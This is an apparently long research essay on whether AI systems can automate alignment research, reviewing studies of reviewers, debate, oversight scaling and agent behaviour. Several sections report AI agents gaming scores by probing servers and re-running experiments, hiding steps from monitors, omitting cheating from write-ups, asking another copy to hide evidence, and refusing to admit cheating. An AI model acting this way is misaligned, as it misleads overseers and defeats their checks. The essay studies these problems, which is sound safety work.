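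A developer could also hand over one kind of task at a time. For example, people might keep making the strategic decisions while AI systems ran the experiments, and give up those decisions only when they had better evidence about the systems' judgement. After a full handoff, the AIs would be responsible for noticing if things were going badly and asking people to step back in, which would help only with problems the AIs could recognise.

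## Evidence on whether reviewers catch convincing but wrong work

Every plan for automating alignment research depends on humans or AIs rejecting bad work, at least until the handoff. Researchers have tested both as reviewers, almost always on work whose faults the researchers already knew, because otherwise they couldn't score the reviews. Most of the evidence therefore comes from maths problems, comprehension questions and papers with planted errors. Reviewers of alignment research will often face harder questions, to which nobody knows the answer.

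### When training rewards approval

The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asking people to rate every answer would take too long, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human ratings.

Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote short programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with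 programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often and accepted many more of the wrong answers.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
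|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

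Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. A tool for catching sabotage may therefore miss flawed work that a model learned to produce because raters liked it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the earlier paper's main result. They re-ran part of the experiment and found that the software had cut the stories very short during training. In 86–88% of cases, too little of the story remained to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to be persuasive instead.

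When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They checked only one of the three settings this way and didn't repeat the human study. They also found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. They say the original team defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

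The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people. They are still some evidence about how well reviewers catch wrong answers, since the reviewers had the whole story and accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. But the reviewers had far too little time, as an average story would take perhaps 15 minutes to read.

The judges in the experiment couldn't check the facts because somebody forgot to attach the story that contained them. Wentworth expects judges of alignment research to be in roughly that position even without such a mistake. If he is right, the faulty set-up may resemble the real problem more closely than the corrected one does, which would make the experiment harder to dismiss.

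### Reviewers who expect the AI to be right

A model that is usually right creates a different difficulty, because trusting it is usually the best policy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI was usually but not always correct, and tested whether simple aids helped them notice its mistakes.

In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people could research the model's long answers online, and some also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

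Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and there will be fewer such things as models improve.

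These participants weren't specialists, and GPT-4 is an old model. An alignment researcher reviewing work in their own field should do better. But reviewers will also be more tempted to trust the AI if it has a long record of good work in fields where people can check it, as Wentworth predicts it will.

### Giving the reviewer an opponent to listen to

Debate between two AI systems should make it harder for one persuasive voice to win. The newest large test of this with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges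 to start with a false belief about the topic.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When judges instead talked to a single AI that argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. Debate clearly helped, but judges still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pooling people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not help. Judgements made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A developer could use confidence to decide which reviews to rely on, but most of the work would still lack a reliable verdict.

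An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller benefit, with debates about COVID-19 raising people's accuracy by 6.9%. AI judges assigned particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the people, at 78.5% against 70.1%. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

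*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In three of the five model pairings tested, adding the critic made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

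In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was correct, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal didn't help, so a single independent critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to establish that these two conditions predict success. If they do, a developer could test for both before relying on a critic, though only on problems where it already had the answers.

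### Whether a critic helps during training

In those experiments, judges assessed work that already existed. Developers also use judgements to train the next model, and this training pushes the model towards errors the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only for measurement.

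With a judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became less and less reliable as a guide to whether an answer was right. The team then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, and gave the critic whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

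The gain of two percentage points is small, but avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more. Developers usually have no answer key for alignment research, so they can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to make a good point. In maths, an answer key can show whether a critic that always wins is right. Without one, a developer whose critic rejected nearly every alignment proposal would have to work out whether the critic was fooling the judge or the proposals were bad.

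### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far a weaker model can fall behind and still supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini". In one game the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program, for instance, and in another it pretends to be an AI trying to escape from a company. Each model received a rating in each role, on the Elo scale that chess uses:

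Chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here H and G are the Houdini's and the Guard's ratings for that game. The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They used the resulting trends to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain where each model supervises a slightly stronger one and every step has to succeed. The Houdini at the end of the chain has a general rating 400 points above the first Guard's, so people would prefer its answers to the Guard's about ten times in eleven.

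| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest of the four, but it is close to no oversight, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. All four estimates get worse as the gap grows. More encouragingly, better judges succeeded more often in the debate game, while better debaters gained almost nothing, presumably because they were arguing against each other.

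These numbers are extrapolations from simple games, and popularity on a website is a rough measure of ability. The researchers also told the Houdinis to win, so the games model scheming better than slop. A weak reviewer can miss an honest error too, but the games don't measure how often.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

The theory of correlated errors predicts that an AI reviewer will miss the mistakes it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Counting how often two models agree was not enough, because accurate models often agree just by both being right. Two models that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time.

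An existing measure called error consistency divides the agreement above that number by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two models in the example matched on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of zero means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and one means they overlap completely. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to every option.

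They then had nine models judge 39 other models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%).

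The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, a second company's model will be a less independent reviewer than it is now. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now about two years old, and it doesn't establish that similarity causes the favouritism.

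Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a true belief and others a false one, then let them discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% before discussion to 48.1% after, a difference that chance could explain. Panels of seven that mixed models from three companies improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the identical panels, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, this pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Mixed panels still seem worth having, even if Goel and colleagues are right that models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

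### Papers with planted errors

The closest thing to a test of research review is to put errors into real papers and count how many a reviewer finds. The most detailed recent study is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which used AI to insert 357 errors into 15 new astrophysics papers and 15 new machine learning papers. The errors included faults in the maths, wrong numbers, misreported citations, and general problems such as a result that contradicts the method. Each type ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers, including the researchers' own system, Skepthical.

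| Reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics | Errors found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 61% | 73% |
| Claude Code with a one-sentence request | 29% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence request | 12% | 11% |

The best systems also found more than half of the subtle errors, and most systems raised few false alarms, though their criticisms of the maths were often wrong. A developer who ran several of these reviewers would catch many ordinary mistakes for little money, and newer models can probably do better.

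The two rows for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show results for the same model with the same tools. Detailed instructions more than doubled the number of errors it found. It just read the paper and replied when given a one-sentence request, but the detailed instructions led it to write and run programs to check the numbers. Even then, it never looked up a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, which has to look up cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. AI reviewers therefore have the same elicitation problem as AI researchers, and their reports won't necessarily reveal it.

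*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a lower detection rate on 115 papers, each with one planted reasoning error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors, but it ran on a much smaller model than the best systems in the other study, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Sometimes the system recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

There is less evidence on how human reviewers compare. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. It suggests that this may match human experts, but 13 papers are too few to support that.

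A bigger limitation is the kind of error that researchers can plant. They need errors that everyone will agree are errors, and the easiest way to make one is to contradict something else in the paper. In a typical example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which planted 145 errors, an altered sentence says that a model was trained and tested on the same data, while the description of the set-up still says that the training and test data were separate. A careful reader can find this contradiction without knowing anything about the field.

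The report on access restrictions described at the start has no such contradiction, because its flaw is a test that nobody thought to include. Zubeldia and colleagues explicitly exclude missing controls and inadequate experiments because these are hard to score. The 81% detection rate is therefore encouraging about errors that a second reading can expose, but it is little evidence about the ones that Wentworth and Bowkis worry about most.

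### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one real case, a developer missed a fault in a model and later corrected it. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

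The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The first account describes the mistake more simply as paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't mention sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

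OpenAI released the update because its numbers on user response were good, even though a few testers were uneasy. But users respond well to sycophantic models, so their approval was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, and a bad thing to train on for the same reason. The testers' vague discomfort turned out to be a better signal of the problem.

OpenAI watched how people used the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

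OpenAI noticed its mistake within days and learned from it, which could be evidence that developers would do the same with automated research. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and the fault appeared in ordinary conversations where anyone could see it. A flattering safety report might have only a dozen readers, all hoping that it is right. OpenAI could also go back to a version that it knew worked better. A developer that had already used a faulty report to train and approve a successor could withdraw the successor, but it would also have to trace every later decision that relied on the report.

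## Evidence on the errors in research done by current models

Experiments with planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but not which mistakes AI systems make in their own research. In 2026 several groups gave AI agents real research problems and examined the results closely. The agents did best when a problem came with a numerical score. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and they often overstated their results.

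### Nine agents and one score

The experiment closest to the plan for automating alignment research is Anthropic's proof of concept, published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system whose work people can't reliably judge. In the main task, the strong model had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered, as in the earlier illustration.

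Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two people only tuned existing methods, and in a week they could not have matched the agents' 800 hours of work. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. Some of the 0.97 is therefore probably due to luck and selection, though hardly all of it, since the best method also did very well on maths problems.

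The methods were understandable. One that scored 0.78 treats the weak model's labels as unreliable evidence. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B, but the weak model's label says B. The method might estimate that, on similar examples, the weak model picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. The strong model trains on these corrected probabilities, and the method then repeats the estimate using the newly trained model's predictions.

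The researchers, who include Leike, say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. This somewhat supports the old claim that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. But here a server tested whether each idea worked, and people only had to check that the agent had obtained its score legitimately.

The nine agents were copies of one model, so their ideas were much less independent than those of nine separate researchers would be. Each agent began with its own, deliberately vague research direction. When the researchers left out these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their final score was a little under three times the human score instead of more than four times.

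### Ways round the score

None of the researchers predicted how the agents would cheat. The agents had no access to the correct labels but worked out how to extract some. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one, and submitted again. If the score went up, the new answer was correct. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this.

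On maths problems, the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak model which solutions were right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the weak model. On programming problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right, or ran the code to see whether it worked.

Researchers often catch such shortcuts by testing a method on data from a different source. That didn't work here because the shortcuts also worked on the new data. For example, if the most common answer is usually right in one set of maths problems, it is usually right in another. The team disqualified the hacks it detected and patched its set-up, but the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's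 summary of the study, concludes that people will have to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to maths and programming. The best scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, which was still about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on programming, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there.

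The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's real training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. The model improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up identifies it as the unreliable-witness method, which had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect the result was partly due to their own implementation, which measured the model's opinions in a very simple way. They also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

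A developer who had seen only the figure of 0.97 would have expected much more from the method. The researchers discovered the overestimate because they could try the method on a production model and measure the result. Researchers may be unable to make this check if their work is about a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Fixing failures that already have benchmarks

In Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran five agents at a time on each of ten known failures, for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method closed, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that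 closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, while one that closed 100% and 0% would score zero.

| Failure | Best score |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
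| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw. The agents made the least progress on sycophancy, and only slightly more on concealed uncertainty and hallucination. These three faults are the most likely to make a model's research misleading. The benchmarks and models differed between failures, which may partly explain the ranking.

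The agents also beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

One part of the study comes very close to having one generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

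This is a striking result for so little data, and probably the best evidence so far that the plan could work. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. An agent like this wouldn't improve its score by looking for breaches spread over several sessions if no benchmark contained any.

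The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI monitor that approved each method. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

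Re-running an experiment can produce a false discovery by itself. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level, so reporting only that run will show an improvement that doesn't exist.

The 2.4% covers only the cheating that AI monitoring caught. The final judge and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents' honest work had a lot in common. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, from a 2023 paper. If that technique has a weakness that the benchmarks miss, nearly all the attempts share it.

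### Research that ends in a write-up

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave agents a more open-ended problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

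Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out the parts that broke the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Readers could not have learned this from the models' write-ups. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged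 the existing work they built on.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. The behaviour resembles the earlier example in which a model throws out 40 inconvenient runs. Nothing suggests the models had a plan beyond the task, but anyone who trusted the write-ups would have been misled.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Giving Fable 5 the text of the paper, as Owen and Bye did, didn't close the gap either. So, at least for this technique, the models have trouble both thinking of the idea and implementing it. The test targeted only one paper, so the percentages might be quite different for another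 discovery.

Epoch has also tested models on its own everyday work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the output against the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run.

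In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra didn't let the models it was testing write enough text, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is close to a pure case of slop, because the agent mistook a fault in its own set-up for a discovery and nothing in the account suggests that it was hiding anything.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round of tests in November, in which none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

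The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and a model judging its own work is the extreme case. Such a system could produce a mediocre first draft, review it favourably, and leave it unrevised.

### Cheating, and owning up to it

Cheating can also corrupt tests of how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model with the same test set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

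| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Measuring dangerous capabilities is part of safety work, so an automated researcher could one day run tests like these on its successor.

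The model also concealed misbehaviour, and in some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A model trying only to pass its current task would have little obvious reason to do that. METR was still somewhat reassured, because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking.

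A month later, the UK AI Security Institute published results on cheating by five models in cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. The cheating rates in *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) range from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for leaked answers. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alarm.

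This makes it less likely that people can find a model's errors simply by asking about them. The Claude models Greenblatt observed typically admitted errors as soon as they were asked, but those were informal observations of two models doing different work. The institute also had models check their own work, and researchers read the models' written reasoning, but neither method caught all the cheating.

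### Whether the errors are shrinking

AI's ability to do research is clearly growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude this from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They are also uneven. According to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, in November 2026 agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. In Epoch's results, Anthropic's best model went from 65% to 82% between October and November while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, assuming Epoch marked both rounds the same way.

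Cheating shows no such steady trend. In the institute's tests, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model made 475 attempts, so chance could easily explain the differences. Up to the middle of the year, OpenAI's models were getting more capable without clearly cheating less.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic look much better. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat, running each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable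 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures aren't comparable with the institute's, because the tasks differ. But the figures vary so widely between current models that general ability can't be the main explanation. The institute likewise thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its model. This means developers can probably do something about cheating, but also that better models won't necessarily stop by themselves.

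METR anticipated results like these in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It considered this especially plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about how the test worked. An outside evaluator can't rule this out with pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

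The same problem arises with innocent mistakes, which can become harder to notice without any model trying to hide them. Suppose reviewers notice 120 errors in 1,000 reports by an older model, and only 30 in 1,000 reports by its successor. These invented figures show two ways that could happen:

| | Errors made | Errors noticed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Newer model, if reviewers still notice three in four | 40 | 30 | 10 |
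| Newer model, if reviewers notice three in ten | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The newer model makes fewer errors in both cases, and the improvement looks the same to reviewers. But in the last row, they miss more errors than before. The number of missed errors could also grow just because there is more research. If the error rate fell to a quarter of its old level while the number of reports grew tenfold, there would be two and a half times as many errors.

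None of the studies above measured how many errors their checks missed, so they can't show which row is more accurate. They do show how much the reviewers depended on having something to compare the work with. Owen and Bye had a human paper that had already solved the problem, and Hong's team was marking tasks it does regularly.

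## What the dispute implies for where safety effort should go

The next safety project should go where it removes the most risk, which may not be the largest danger, because some large dangers are hard to reduce. So even if flawed research is the larger danger, preventing it may not deserve most of the money and researchers.

### Why the larger danger may not deserve the next project

Suppose scheming carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and flawed research carries 30%. A project that removes a twentieth of the risk from scheming lowers that risk by 0.5 percentage points, while one that removes a hundredth of the risk from flawed research lowers it by only 0.3 points, even though that risk is three times as large.

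This subtraction assumes the two dangers never occur together. If they are independent and either alone would cause a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Preventing scheming then makes no difference in the 30% of cases where flawed research would cause a catastrophe anyway, so the gap between the two projects narrows.

| Project | Gain if the dangers never coincide | Gain if they are independent |
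|---|---|---|
| Removes 1/20 of the risk from scheming | 0.50 points | 0.35 points |
| Removes 1/100 of the risk from flawed research | 0.30 points | 0.27 points |
| Removes 1/40 of the risk from scheming and 1/100 of the risk from flawed research | 0.55 points | 0.45 points |

A project that reduces the risks from both scheming and flawed but non-deceptive alignment research can be more valuable than a project devoted to either one, even if it does only half as much about scheming as a project devoted to scheming.

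The number of people already working on a problem also matters, because early work usually achieves more than later work. Suppose each doubling of the people working on a danger removes a tenth of its risk. Adding 20 people to a field of 400 would then cut the 10% risk from scheming by about 0.07 percentage points. Adding 20 people to a field of 20 would cut the 30% risk from flawed research by 3 points, about forty times as much. Only a factor of three comes from the larger risk, and the rest comes from the smaller field.

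All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Flawed research isn't a single field whose members can be counted. AI companies already have a strong reason to make their models' answers more accurate, because customers notice mistakes. They have less commercial reason to check how good an AI's judgement is about a system that doesn't exist yet, so public and charitable funders can probably add more by supporting that work.

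### Making models less sloppy

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski proposes that people who care about safety should help AI reason better, even where others would call this capabilities research. Demski calls the aim "coherence" and gives four examples. A coherent model would apply its understanding of morality when writing code as well as when answering questions about ethics. It would carry knowledge from one setting to another, unlike the model in the earlier example, which could have listed breaches across several sessions but didn't think of them when designing its test. It would also correct its mistakes instead of defending them and know the limits of its knowledge.

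The proposal grew out of Demski's attempts to use the models of early 2025 for mathematical research. They often returned a plausible proof that assumed, in one of its steps, what it was supposed to prove. Demski would have expected a model fluent in mathematics to write valid steps but fail to reach the conclusion. As the models improved, the holes took longer to find. AI has since proved major theorems with certificates that a computer can check, so this no longer fairly describes what it can do in mathematics. It may still describe fuzzy work, where no program can reject a bad step.

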